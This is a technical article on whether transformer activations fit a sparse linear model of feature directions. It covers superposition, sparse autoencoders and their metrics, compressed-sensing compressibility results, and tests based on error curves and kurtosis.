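# Testing whether neural activations follow a sparse linear model

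## The sparse linear model and the assumptions inside it

A neural network processes its input through a series of layers, with the intermediate results stored as lists of numbers. A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one such list for each token position at each layer. Each list is an *activation*, a vector x with d entries, where d is 768 in the small GPT-2 model and several thousand in larger models. Researchers often study activations from the *residual stream*, the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds its output to.

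The single entries of an activation seldom have an obvious meaning. Research that tries to explain networks from the inside therefore often starts from a guess about how the whole vector breaks down. The guess is that the network represents a great many properties of the text, called *features* ("this passage is in French", "a quotation is still open"), that each feature has its own direction in the d-dimensional space, and that an activation is the sum of the directions for the few features present at that position:

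$$x = a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + \dots + a_m f_m + \varepsilon$$

Here each direction $f_i$ is a unit vector, the coefficient $a_i$ is the strength of feature i, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. In this *sparse linear model*, there are more directions than dimensions (m is larger than d), and nearly all the coefficients are zero for any one activation. The same m directions must be used for every activation. Without this requirement, the model would trivially fit any activation, because every vector is a multiple of its own direction.

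The equation is older than language models. Olshausen and Field used it in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) to account for cells in the visual cortex, treating an image as a sum of a few elements from a set large enough that the elements overlap. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), Arora, Li and colleagues applied it to word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. They argued that the vector for "tie" is a weighted sum of the vectors its senses (the garment, the drawn match) would have had as separate words. To test this, they merged randomly chosen pairs of words into single made-up words and compared the resulting vectors with the predicted sums. With one standard embedding method, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 for ten merged pairs and 0.77 for 30,000, so the sum was a decent approximation that became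 less accurate as more pairs were merged.

A word vector averages over all uses of the word, but an activation belongs to one place in one text, so treating it as a sum needs a different justification. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives one. A network with more useful features than dimensions can store the extra ones along overlapping directions, provided they rarely occur together, which the paper calls *superposition*. In its smallest demonstration, a network had to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) fitted dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions to a one-layer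 language model with 512 neurons. The paper leaves open whether networks really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

### Three directions in a plane

Take d = 2 and m = 3, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1 = (1, 0), \quad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so these three overlap, and the inner product of any two is −½. Suppose only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, so that x = (1, 0). The simplest way to read a feature off an activation is to take the inner product with its direction. This correctly gives 1 for feature 1, but it also gives −½ for each of the other two, which are absent. These false readings are called *interference*. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes them here.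 Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this recovery is exact at every strength as long as only one feature is present.

With features 1 and 2 both present at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1. The ReLU sets the −1 to zero, which leaves the right two features at half their strength. With all three present equally, the directions cancel and x is the zero vector, the same as when no features are present. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three directions for red, green and blue and gives a less extreme collision, in which a dark red with coefficients (⅓, 0, 0) and a salmon with (1, ⅔, ⅔) both map to the vector (⅓, 0). These collisions happen because adding the same amount to all three coefficients never changes x.

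If at most two coefficients may be nonzero and none may be negative, the ambiguity disappears, because only one code in each colliding family has zero as its smallest coefficient. Limiting the number of nonzero coefficients is not enough by itself, because $f_1 + f_2$ also equals $-f_3$, which uses a single feature with a negative coefficient.

Directions can overlap less in high-dimensional spaces. The largest overlap among m unit directions in d dimensions is at least $\sqrt{(m-d)/(d(m-1))}$. This bound is ½ for the three directions above, so no other arrangement can reduce their largest overlap, but it is only about 0.015 for 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions. Small interferences still add up when many features are present at once, so the model needs sparsity as well as many dimensions.

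### Six assumptions that can fail separately

The equation's first assumption is that the features' contributions add. The residual stream is a sum of layer outputs, but that doesn't guarantee this, because each layer's output could be any function of the features. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) reports a test of addition in an image network. The vector for a picture of an elephant plus the vector for a picture of a pink ball came close to the vector for a picture with both. Across ten such cases, the match beat a baseline for the network's vectors but not for the raw pixels. Ten cases is a small sample, and the test only concerns addition, which could hold for any number of directions, with or without sparsity.

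The model also represents each feature as a single direction. A cyclic property, like the day of the week, may need a plane instead. A sum of several directions can still approximate such a feature, but no single direction represents all of it.

Sparsity means that only a few coefficients are nonzero at a time. Compressibility is a looser version in which the rest can be small instead of zero. Overcompleteness means that m exceeds d, which distinguishes the model from accounts in which the d neurons are the features.

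The equation doesn't say how often features fire, how strongly, or which ones fire together, so a complete model has to specify these too. Toy models usually activate each feature with a fixed probability, independently of the others, and draw its strength uniformly from an interval. Properties of real text clearly aren't distributed this way.

Finally, the noise has to be small and unstructured. Without limits on $\varepsilon$, the equation holds for any data, since one can pick directions and coefficients at random and call the difference noise. Shi and colleagues define their version of the term as "unmodeled structure or noise". Pure noise is harmless in a test, but structure in the leftover means that the sum has missed something, possibly a dense component that involves many directions at once.

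Another claim, that a linear map can read the features back out of the activation, often accompanies these six but is separate from them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng) calls this linear accessibility and distinguishes it from linear representation, in which features enter the activation as a weighted sum. In the plane example, the representation was perfectly linear, but the linear readings were wrong.

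### What a sparse autoencoder uses and what it leaves open

The usual tool for finding the directions is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that compresses nothing but has to rebuild each activation from a mostly empty code:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\, x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\, z + b_{dec}$$

The code z has n entries. The columns of $W_{dec}$ form the *dictionary*, and one column together with its coefficient is a *latent*. The researcher chooses n, whereas nobody knows m. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average of

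$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

where S is a penalty on codes that are not sparse and λ sets its weight.

Bricken and colleagues used a ReLU for σ and the sum of the coefficients (the L1 norm) for S. This penalizes the size of the coefficients as well as their number. For a single latent of true strength a, the minimum of $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is at $z = a - \lambda/2$, so every active coefficient comes out too small. Two later variants avoid this problem. The TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) scaled it up to 16 million latents. The JumpReLU SAE, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), leaves an entry unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Its penalty is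 the number of nonzero entries. That number changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so training uses a smoothed estimate of the gradient.

Two numbers describe the result. *L0* is the average number of nonzero entries in the code per activation. The *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) is the squared error divided by the total variance around the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

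An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than predicting the mean every time. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) points out that a bad enough SAE can score above 1. A low FVU can also hide large errors. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits FVU into the error along one dominant direction and the error in everything else, each weighted by its share of the variance. If the dominant direction holds 90% of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it exactly but fails to explain half of the remaining variance, the total FVU is only 0.05.

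The objective treats the six assumptions quite unevenly:

| Assumption | Its place in SAE training |
|---|---|
| Contributions add | The decoder can only produce weighted sums |
| One direction per feature | Each latent has one direction, but nothing ties a latent to a feature |
| Few features active | The penalty or the limit k forces this, at a level the researcher picks |
| More directions than dimensions | The researcher usually sets n above d; the true m stays unknown |
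| A stated firing distribution | Almost entirely open |
| Small, unstructured noise | Training makes the leftover small; no term checks it for structure |

An SAE does not fully specify how its latents fire, so it is not yet a generative model from which one could sample artificial activations. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that one can read the loss probabilistically, with the squared error as a likelihood and the penalty as a prior over codes. This prior treats every token position as an independent draw with the same expected sparsity. The L1 penalty corresponds to an exponential distribution for each coefficient, so a code sampled from it would contain no zeros. The TopK rule fixes how many latents fire, but not which ones or how strongly. Sampling from a fitted SAE therefore requires a separate distribution of codes.

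The encoder adds its own assumptions. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) find in *Projecting Assumptions* that ReLU and JumpReLU encoders suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate, while TopK suits concepts that differ by angle and all need the same number of latents. An SAE can therefore fail on data that fit the sparse linear model exactly. In the plane example, no single ReLU layer recovers every two-feature code, because weights that give the correct value for feature 1 when it occurs with feature 2 give the wrong value when it occurs with feature 3. Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a weak encoder because they were concerned that a stronger method would recover features that the network itself cannot access. That is reasonable, but it means a poor SAE score is not by itself evidence against the model.

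A low reconstruction error is weaker evidence for the sparse linear model than it may seem, because an SAE returns some $\hat{x}$ for any vector and training reduces the error on whatever data it gets. Suppose the data are a round cloud of random points in the plane, with no features, and the dictionary has 12 directions spaced evenly around the circle. A TopK encoder with k = 1 projects each point onto the nearest direction, which gives an FVU of about 0.02 with an L0 of 1. Gao and colleagues note that, in the limit, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent can reconstruct everything perfectly and have no structure of interest. A real SAE cannot cover a space of thousands of dimensions this way, so its low error is some evidence for the model. The strength of that evidence depends on the error the SAE would reach on data without features.

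### Three claims that need different evidence

People who report that an SAE "works" may mean any of three claims. The approximation claim is that a sum of a few dictionary directions closely approximates the activations. The generation claim is that the activations arose as such sums, with the stated sparsity and noise. The recovery claim is that the fitted dictionary's directions are the ones the network uses. The round cloud satisfies the approximation claim but not the generation claim.

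Even when the generation claim holds, a sparse dictionary can fail to recover the true features. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) describes a network that represents coloured shapes with three colour directions and three shape directions, so each object activates two of the six. A dictionary with at least nine latents could instead learn one for each combination, such as "red circle". If features are either on or off, this dictionary reconstructs the activations equally well with one active latent instead of two, so a penalty on the number of active latents would favour it over a dictionary of the six original directions.

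Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, also distinguished two versions of the idea that features are directions. In the weak version, some or many of the features a network uses are directions, while in the strong version all or nearly all are. He judged the weak version well supported and the strong one much more speculative. In a later comment under *Aren't the MLPs in a transformer straightforward examples of this?*, he narrowed his support for the weak version to roughly the claim that one can often find cases where a network fairly uncontroversially represents something with a direction.

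The sparse linear model is a strong version because it is an equation for the whole activation. Finding well-behaved directions for a hundred named properties would support the weak version but leave the rest of the vector unexplained. Neither version requires each feature to be understandable to a person. Smith treats that as a further assumption and gives the example of a loop counter in an internal procedure, which could have its own direction without corresponding to anything in the text.

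## Exactly sparse, compressible and dense vectors

How well a few directions can approximate an activation depends on how much its coefficients differ in size. Suppose one code has 50 nonzero entries, and another has 50 large entries and thousands of small ones. An SAE that keeps 50 latents may reconstruct both about equally well, but only the first code is sparse in the sense of the equation. To tell them apart, one has to measure the error of a k-term approximation at many values of k.

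### The error left by the k largest coefficients

Take a code $a = (a_1, \dots, a_m)$ and keep only k of its entries. The smallest loss comes from keeping the k largest in absolute value. This loss is the *best k-term approximation error*:

$$\sigma_k(a) = \min_{\lVert b \rVert_0 \le k} \lVert a - b \rVert_2 = \sqrt{|a|_{(k+1)}^2 + \dots + |a|_{(m)}^2}$$

Here $\lVert b \rVert_0$ counts the nonzero entries of b, and $|a|_{(i)}$ is the i-th largest absolute value in a. The code's *energy* is the sum of its squared entries, and dividing $\sigma_k^2$ by it gives the share of the energy that keeping only k terms leaves out. The code (4, −2, 1, 0, 0) has an energy of 21, so keeping one term leaves out 5/21, or 24%, keeping two leaves out 5%, and keeping three leaves out nothing. The reconstruction of the activation leaves out the same share if the dictionary directions are perpendicular, but the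 two shares can differ if the directions overlap.

A code is *exactly sparse* if this error reaches zero at some k much smaller than m. It is *compressible* if the error never reaches zero early but shrinks quickly. Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, use a power law as the definition:

$$|a|_{(k)} \le C\, k^{-r}, \qquad r > 1$$

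The error then falls at least as fast as $k^{-(r-1/2)}$. For example, if the k-th largest coefficient is $k^{-1.5}$, the ten largest leave out 0.4% of the energy and the hundred largest leave out 0.004%. A *dense* code is neither exactly sparse nor compressible. In the extreme case, all m entries have the same size, and k terms leave out a fraction 1 − k/m of the energy.

### Why recovery can work without exact sparsity

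Compressed sensing is the theory of recovering a long vector from fewer linear measurements than it has entries. An activation fits this description, since x = Fa + ε gives d measurements of a code with m entries, where F is the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. The standard method picks, among all codes that reproduce x to within the noise, the one with the smallest L1 norm. If the noise has length at most η, Candes and colleagues proved that the recovered code $\hat a$ satisfies

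$$\lVert \hat a - a \rVert_2 \le C_1\, \eta + C_2\, \frac{\lVert a - a_S \rVert_1}{\sqrt S}$$

where $a_S$ keeps the S largest entries of a and sets the rest to zero. For a reasonably well-behaved F, the two constants are about 12 and 9.

This holds for every code, sparse or not. If the code has at most S nonzero entries, the second term vanishes. If the code follows the power law, the second term shrinks at the same rate as the best S-term error, so the method does nearly as well as keeping the S largest entries of the true code. The theorem doesn't require the small coefficients to be zero, so if a recovery method works on activations, that is evidence that their codes have small tails, but not that the tails are zero.

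*Compressive neural representation of sparse, high-dimensional probabilities* (Pitkow, 2012) describes a simulation in which the vectors to recover were compressible but not exactly sparse. They were probability distributions over the states of small random networks. These networks assign every state a positive probability, so no entry was zero, but the sorted probabilities fell faster than 1/rank. One run measured a distribution over 1,024 states with only 50 functions. L1 recovery got the probable states right and set the improbable ones to zero, so the zeros in the recovered vector came from the method and not from the original distribution. Across runs, the recovery kept over 90% of the total probability.

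The guarantee has a condition on F: every small set of its columns must behave almost like perpendicular vectors. Let $\delta_S$ be the smallest number for which

$$(1-\delta_S)\lVert c \rVert^2 \le \lVert F_T\, c \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta_S)\lVert c \rVert^2$$

for every set T of up to S columns and all coefficients c. The theorem needs $\delta_{3S} + 3\delta_{4S} < 2$. A single pair of directions with a cosine similarity of 0.5 is enough to violate this, so the three directions in the plane have no guarantee, and neither does a dictionary with near-duplicates. The condition is sufficient and not necessary, so recovery may still work without it.

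Random directions in many dimensions meet the condition if the code is sparse enough. Klindt and colleagues apply the argument to neural activations, where d must exceed a constant times K log(m/K) for K active features out of m. For exact recovery with random Gaussian directions, *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics* (Gribonval, Cevher and Davies, 2011) puts the requirement at roughly 2eK ln(m/K). With 4,096 dimensions and 65,536 features, that allows about 120 active features at a time.

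All of this assumes that F is known. Gleichman and Eldar (2010), in *Blind Compressed Sensing*, write that standard recovery requires knowing the sparsity basis in advance, and they had to add constraints on the basis to get a unique solution without that knowledge. An SAE has to learn its dictionary from the same activations it reconstructs, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

### Keeping the largest 10 percent

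The power law describes a single vector. To ask what kind of process produces compressible codes, one needs a probability distribution for the coefficients. Gribonval and colleagues take the simplest case, in which all m coefficients are independent draws from one density, and let m grow while the kept fraction κ = k/m stays fixed. The missed share of the energy then settles to a fixed number:

$$G(\kappa) = \frac{\int_0^{t} u^2\, p(u)\, du}{\int_0^{\infty} u^2\, p(u)\, du}, \qquad P(|X| > t) = \kappa$$

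Here p is the probability density of a coefficient's absolute value, and t is the cut-off that a fraction κ of these absolute values exceed. The numerator is the energy of the coefficients below the cut-off, and the denominator is the total energy.

Set κ = 0.1. For standard Gaussian coefficients, 10% of draws exceed t = 1.645 in absolute value. The total energy per coefficient is 1, and integration by parts gives the energy below the cut-off, with φ as the Gaussian density:

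$$G(0.1) = P(|X| < t) - 2t\,\varphi(t) = 0.9 - 2(1.645)(0.1031) \approx 0.56$$

For Laplace coefficients, whose density is $\tfrac12 e^{-|x|}$, the absolute value exceeds t with probability $e^{-t}$, so t = ln 10 ≈ 2.303. The total energy is 2, and

$$G(0.1) = \tfrac12\left[2 - (2 + 2t + t^2)\,e^{-t}\right] = 1 - 0.1\,(1 + 2.303 + 2.651) \approx 0.40$$

For a code with 5% nonzero entries, keeping the largest 10% misses no energy, because they include every nonzero entry. The table below gives the share of energy missed at other fractions. It also includes Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which produces very large values more often than the Laplace distribution does.

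| Fraction kept | Gaussian | Laplace | Student's t (3 d.f.) | 5% nonzero, Gaussian sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 84% | 64% | 35% |
| 5% | 72% | 58% | 42% | 0% |
| 10% | 56% | 40% | 29% | 0% |
| 20% | 35% | 22% | 16% | 0% |

Laplace coefficients are closer to Gaussian ones than people often assume. The columns differ mostly in how often very large values occur, rather than in how many values lie close to zero.

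### The moment rule and the Laplace distribution

To decide when a distribution counts as compressible, Gribonval and colleagues compare two ways of recovering the code from x = Fa. The entries of F are independent Gaussian draws and there is no noise. One method is least squares, which returns the code with the smallest L2 norm that reproduces x. On average it misses a share 1 − d/m of the code's energy, whatever the code looks like. The other is an oracle that already knows which k entries are largest and fits only those. Its relative error is

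$$\frac{G(k/m)}{1 - k/d}$$

A larger k lowers the numerator but makes the fit less stable, which the denominator reflects. The oracle has an unfair advantage over any real sparse method, so if it does worse than least squares even with the best k, sparsity does not help recover such a code.

The result is a rule based on the second and fourth moments of a coefficient X:

| Moments | Compressible? | Examples |
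|---|---|---|
| E X² infinite | Yes | Student's t with up to 2 degrees of freedom |
| E X² finite, E X⁴ infinite | Depends on the distribution | Student's t with between 2 and 4 degrees of freedom: somewhat; density proportional to \|x\|/(x²+1)³: essentially not |
| E X⁴ finite | No | Gaussian, Laplace and all other generalized Gaussians |

When the second moment is infinite, a few very large draws dominate the sum of squares, so G(κ) is zero for every positive κ. The relative error of L1 recovery then tends to zero at any fixed ratio d/m, however small.

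The role of the fourth moment takes one more step. Scale X so that E X² = 1, and let T(κ) = 1 − G(κ) be the share of the energy in the largest fraction κ of the coefficients. The oracle can beat least squares at a given d/m only if T(κ) exceeds 2√κ − κ at some κ below d/m. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$T(\kappa) \le \sqrt{\kappa}\; \sqrt{\int_t^\infty u^4\, p(u)\, du}$$

If the fourth moment is finite, the second factor goes to zero as κ shrinks and the cut-off t rises. For small enough κ, the largest coefficients therefore hold too little energy, and the oracle performs worse than the method it is compared with when d/m is below some critical ratio.

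For Laplace coefficients, the critical ratio d/m is about 0.15. A dictionary of 65,536 random directions in 4,096 dimensions is well below that, at 0.0625. Least squares would miss 94% of the code's energy, and the oracle would do even worse. Yet the least-squares code reproduces the activation exactly, so a code can be almost entirely wrong and still give a perfect reconstruction. In practice, L1 recovery needs far more measurements than the oracle. In simulations with 256 Laplace coefficients, it beat least squares only when d/m was above about 0.65.

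This undercuts the usual justification of the L1 penalty, which is that real coefficients roughly follow the prior it corresponds to. That prior is exponential or, if negative values are allowed, Laplace with the same distribution of sizes. But a typical vector of independent Laplace draws is rather flat, and the L1 method recovers it badly. The penalty's success at finding sparse codes therefore doesn't imply that it describes how the codes arose. Gribonval and colleagues attribute that success to the penalty's kink at zero, which pushes small coefficients to exactly zero, and to the compressibility of the data.

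Recovery guarantees don't help in the Laplace case either. One version bounds the L1 error by a constant times the best k-term error. The constant is at least 2, and it is finite only if k is at most about 18% of m. Laplace coefficients have more than half of their L1 norm outside the largest 18%, so the bound is at least as large as the L1 norm of the code, and an all-zero estimate would satisfy it.

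### Where the moment rule stops applying

The rule's "no" applies in the limit where d/m becomes arbitrarily small, and it can mislead at the fractions people use. Cevher's earlier list of compressible distributions includes the log-normal, which the moment rule would exclude because all its moments are finite. For log-normal coefficients $e^{2Z}$, where Z is a standard Gaussian, keeping the largest 10% loses only 0.3% of the energy and keeping the largest 1% loses 5%, so the code is very compressible for any practical SAE.

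The rule also covers only distributions with a density, so it excludes any distribution with positive probability at exactly zero. For example, a code with 95% zeros and 5% Gaussian entries is exactly sparse but has a finite fourth moment. A finite fourth moment therefore doesn't show that a code is dense. Moments computed from a finite sample are also always finite, so a researcher can only get an infinite one from a fitted distribution.

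The distribution chosen to model the coefficients can change the conclusion about compressibility, as Gribonval and colleagues found with photographs. They sorted the wavelet and cosine-transform coefficients of image patches by size. Student's t and generalized Pareto curves with infinite variance matched the sorted sizes well, which implies that images are compressible. A generalized Gaussian also fit the histogram of 8 × 8 patches well, but it has finite moments, which implies that images are incompressible. At higher resolutions, the generalized Gaussian still matched the many small coefficients, but its overall fit got worse. A histogram consists mostly of small coefficients, so it gives little information about the few large ones that determine compressibility.

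The assumption of independence is a bigger problem for activations. *Compressibility Analysis of Asymptotically Mean Stationary Processes* (Silva, 2021) extends the analysis to long sequences of dependent coefficients whose running averages converge. If the averages converge to the same values in every realization, the error curve still depends only on the distribution of a single coefficient; otherwise, each realization has its own curve.

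Codes for text may well behave in the second way, since some tokens could need many more features than others. Suppose half of the activations have 2% nonzero entries and the other half have 8%, and all nonzero entries are equal in size. A given entry is nonzero 5% of the time, so the formula for independent coefficients predicts that the largest 5% of entries include all the nonzero ones. In fact, they include all of them for half of the activations but miss 37.5% of them for the other half. The entries of a code also have no natural order and can have very different firing rates, so even Silva's extension applies to them only loosely.

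### What an error curve can separate

A single reconstruction score doesn't identify the kind of code behind it. Someone who trained SAEs at only one L0, for example, could not distinguish Laplace coefficients from an exactly sparse code in which 16.8% of the entries are nonzero, all with the same magnitude. Keeping the largest 10% of entries loses 40% of the energy in both codes. Keeping 5% loses 70% in the sparse code and 58% in the Laplace code. Keeping 16.8% loses nothing in the sparse code but more than a quarter in the Laplace code.

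The whole curve of squared error against k can distinguish these cases, because going from k − 1 to k terms lowers the error by exactly $|a|_{(k)}^2$, the square of the k-th largest coefficient. If a code has K nonzero entries and a little noise, the curve is steep up to K and nearly flat afterwards. For a power law, the curve has no abrupt bend and is close to a straight line on log-log axes. Gaussian and Laplace codes also give no abrupt bend, but their error stays high until k is a sizable fraction of m.

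The sharpness of the bend depends on the size of the smallest nonzero coefficients. If 5% of the entries are nonzero and equal in size, the largest 4% of entries leave out 20% of the energy, and the next 1% contain all of the rest. If the nonzero entries have Gaussian sizes, many of them are close to zero, and the largest 4% leave out only 0.4%. The curve then flattens well before the true k, and a little noise hides the point where it reaches zero. The bend is visible only if active features are clearly stronger than the noise, which the sparse linear model by itself doesn't guarantee.

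When directions overlap, finding the best k for a given activation is computationally hard in general, so measured curves come from approximate methods. The curve also isn't quite flat after the bend, because with many directions to choose from, one will fit some of the noise by chance. In 4,096 dimensions, the best of 65,536 random directions removes roughly half a percent of the energy of pure noise. If 50 features are active with equal strength and little overlap, each correct direction removes about 2% of the activation's energy, so the change of slope should be visible with the right dictionary.

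### How a fitted dictionary blurs the bend

Signal processing has long had to deal with slightly wrong dictionaries. *Reconciling Compressive Sampling Systems for Spectrally-sparse Continuous-time Signals* (2011) gives the example of a sum of a few pure tones, which can be sparse in a set of waves that fit a time window of length T but not in the waves that fit a slightly longer window. A researcher who used the wrong waves would conclude that the signal was not sparse. *Sensitivity to basis mismatch in compressed sensing* (Chi, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2010) goes further and states that no physical field is sparse in a basis known in advance.

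Errors in a fitted dictionary can cause the same mistake. Suppose each learned direction has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true one, and the true directions are perpendicular. The best multiple of a learned direction then misses 1 − 0.95², or about 10%, of its feature's energy, so the reconstruction misses about a tenth of the energy even with the right k latents active. Further latents can recover some of this energy, which makes the error decline gradually past the true k. Unlike ordinary noise, the missing part also grows with the strength of the active features. Herman and Strohmer (2009), in *General Deviants*, therefore treat errors in the matrix as multiplicative noise, and show that recovery remains stable under suitable conditions.

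Training also distorts the other side of the bend, where L0 is below its true value. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with correlated firing and an average of 11 active features. They compared trained SAEs with an SAE that had the true directions built in. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73 and the correct one had 4.88. The trained SAE did better by mixing features that tend to occur together, so that one active latent represented several of them. At an L0 of 11, training found the true features and the advantage disappeared. The trained SAE's error curve therefore starts lower and falls less steeply towards the true L0 than the correct SAE's curve, which makes the bend shallower.

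More training doesn't fix this, because the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the expected error when the SAE's L0 is below the true L0, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved. In a smaller simulation with a true L0 of 2, an SAE that started from the correct directions moved away from them when its L0 was set to 1.8. SAEs whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training ended with the right features, while those whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones. To get an error curve from one dictionary, it is therefore better to learn the dictionary at a generous L0 and then lower k.

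They also propose finding the true L0 without looking for a bend, by choosing the L0 that minimizes the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of dictionary directions. In the toy data this average was lowest at an L0 of 11, because the mixed latents at other settings shared components. In the language model Gemma-2-2b, the L0 chosen this way matched the one at which small sets of latents best predicted known properties of the text. The method assumes that a true L0 exists. The toy data had one by construction, so the method's success there is not evidence that a language model has one.

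The weakness of the SAE encoder adds a further error unrelated to the data. Klindt and colleagues note that more expressive encoders recover codes better, so it makes sense to fix the dictionary and then compute the curve with a stronger method of finding the code. Even then, a missing bend is weak evidence against exact sparsity, because small coefficients, varying numbers of active features and an imperfect dictionary can each remove it. A clear bend would be more informative if it stays at the same k when the dictionary is retrained at other values of L0.

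## What samples can reveal about a hidden sparse code

An error curve requires a dictionary, and a poor dictionary can hide real sparsity. Tests that use only the activations avoid this problem, but some signs of sparsity become very faint when many features are active at once, and others have explanations that don't involve features. More data makes the faint signs easier to detect, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations.

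### Sums of many features look Gaussian

The simplest test takes the inner product of every activation with a fixed unit vector u and looks at the distribution of the resulting numbers y. A sparse coefficient is usually zero and occasionally large, so it has heavier tails than a Gaussian. The usual measure of this is the *excess kurtosis*, which for a variable with mean zero is

$$\frac{E[y^4]}{E[y^2]^2} - 3$$

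A Gaussian has an excess kurtosis of 0. The coefficient of a feature that fires at one position in a thousand, with strength 1 and a random sign, has an excess kurtosis of 997.

An activation mixes many such features, and the central limit theorem pushes the sum towards a Gaussian. Suppose m features fire independently with probability p = k/m, so that about k are active at a time, each with strength 1 and a random sign. Feature i contributes $\pm c_i$ to y when it is active, where $c_i = u \cdot f_i$. The quantity $E[y^4] - 3E[y^2]^2$, called the fourth cumulant, adds up across independent terms just as variances do. Feature i has variance $p c_i^2$ and fourth cumulant $(p - 3p^2)c_i^4$, so the excess kurtosis of the sum is

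$$\frac{(p-3p^2)\sum c_i^4}{\left(p \sum c_i^2\right)^2}$$

If the feature directions are random, each $c_i$ is roughly Gaussian with variance 1/d. The sum of the $c_i^2$ is then about m/d, and the sum of the $c_i^4$ is about 3m/d². Substituting these gives

$$\frac{3(1-3p)}{mp} \approx \frac{3}{k}$$

The dimension d cancels, and m hardly matters as long as the features are rare. With 60 active features, the excess kurtosis is only 0.05.

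The excess kurtosis of N independent Gaussian samples has a standard error of about $\sqrt{24/N}$. With ten thousand samples, the standard error is 0.049, which is too large to detect an excess of 0.05. With a million samples, it falls to 0.005, which is small enough. The number of samples needed grows with k². Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so a million token positions provide less information than a million independent samples.

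The excess is smallest, and so hardest to detect, when all features are equally strong. Varying strengths multiply it by $E[a^4]/E[a^2]^2$, which is 3 for Gaussian strengths and 6 for exponential ones. They also make the excess harder to interpret, since a value of 0.05 could come from 60 equally strong features or from 360 features with exponential strengths.

The signal is much stronger if u is the direction of a feature, because that feature then contributes its full strength while the others contribute only their small overlaps. With 65,536 random directions in 4,096 dimensions and 60 active features, the excess kurtosis along a feature is about 3.8. But nobody knows these directions in advance, and a search for them can find high kurtosis in pure noise. If u points at any one of a million Gaussian samples in 4,096 dimensions, that sample's length of about 64, raised to the fourth power,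 is enough to bring the excess kurtosis of the whole set to about 17. A direction found by maximizing kurtosis therefore has to be tested on new samples.

Researchers in other fields also use kurtosis to judge whether they have separated a mixture. *Independent Component Extraction from the Incomplete Coordinate Time Series* compares two ways of splitting satellite-positioning data into 24 components. One set was clearly less Gaussian, and the paper treats this as proof that its components mix fewer signals. This conclusion follows only if nothing else can change the kurtosis.

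### Heavy tails without sparse features

Suppose each sample is drawn from a zero-mean Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, and this variance is 0.5 for half of the samples and 1.5 for the other half. Let $y$ be the projection of a sample onto any unit vector. A zero-mean Gaussian with variance $v$ has a fourth moment of $3v^2$, so averaging over both halves gives $E[y^2] = 1$ and $E[y^4] = 3 \times 1.25 = 3.75$. The excess kurtosis is therefore 0.75 in every direction. The data contain no features, but someone who applied the $3/k$ formula would infer that four were active.

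*Random cascades on wavelet trees* (Wainwright, Simoncelli and Willsky, 2000) calls this kind of variable a *Gaussian scale mixture* and defines it as $\sqrt{z}$ times a Gaussian vector, where z is an independent positive random variable. The excess kurtosis of each component is three times the variance of z divided by the square of z's mean. The family includes the Laplace distribution, so coefficients that match the usual sparse prior can also arise from a Gaussian whose variance changes.

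The 3/k result is an example of the same effect. When K random features are active, y is approximately Gaussian with variance K/d. If the features fire independently, K has a mean of k and a variance of about k, so the formula for scale mixtures gives an excess kurtosis of 3/k. If exactly 60 features fire at every position, the excess disappears along a random direction, although the code is just as sparse. So excess kurtosis along random directions shows only that the overall strength of the activations varies.

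| Data in 4,096 dimensions | Excess kurtosis, random direction | Excess kurtosis, direction of a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Independent features, about 60 active | 0.05 | 3.8 |
| Exactly 60 features active | about 0 | 3.8 |
| Gaussian with variance 0.5 or 1.5 | 0.75 | no features; 0.75 in every direction |

One remedy is to divide each activation by its length. In thousands of dimensions, the length is a very good estimate of the scale, so this removes both the 0.05 and the 0.75 while leaving the 3.8 almost unchanged. Dividing by length doesn't help if the scales of different directions vary separately. For example, a dense component of the activation could be small in some texts and large in others, which would give its direction heavy tails even though the component is always active.

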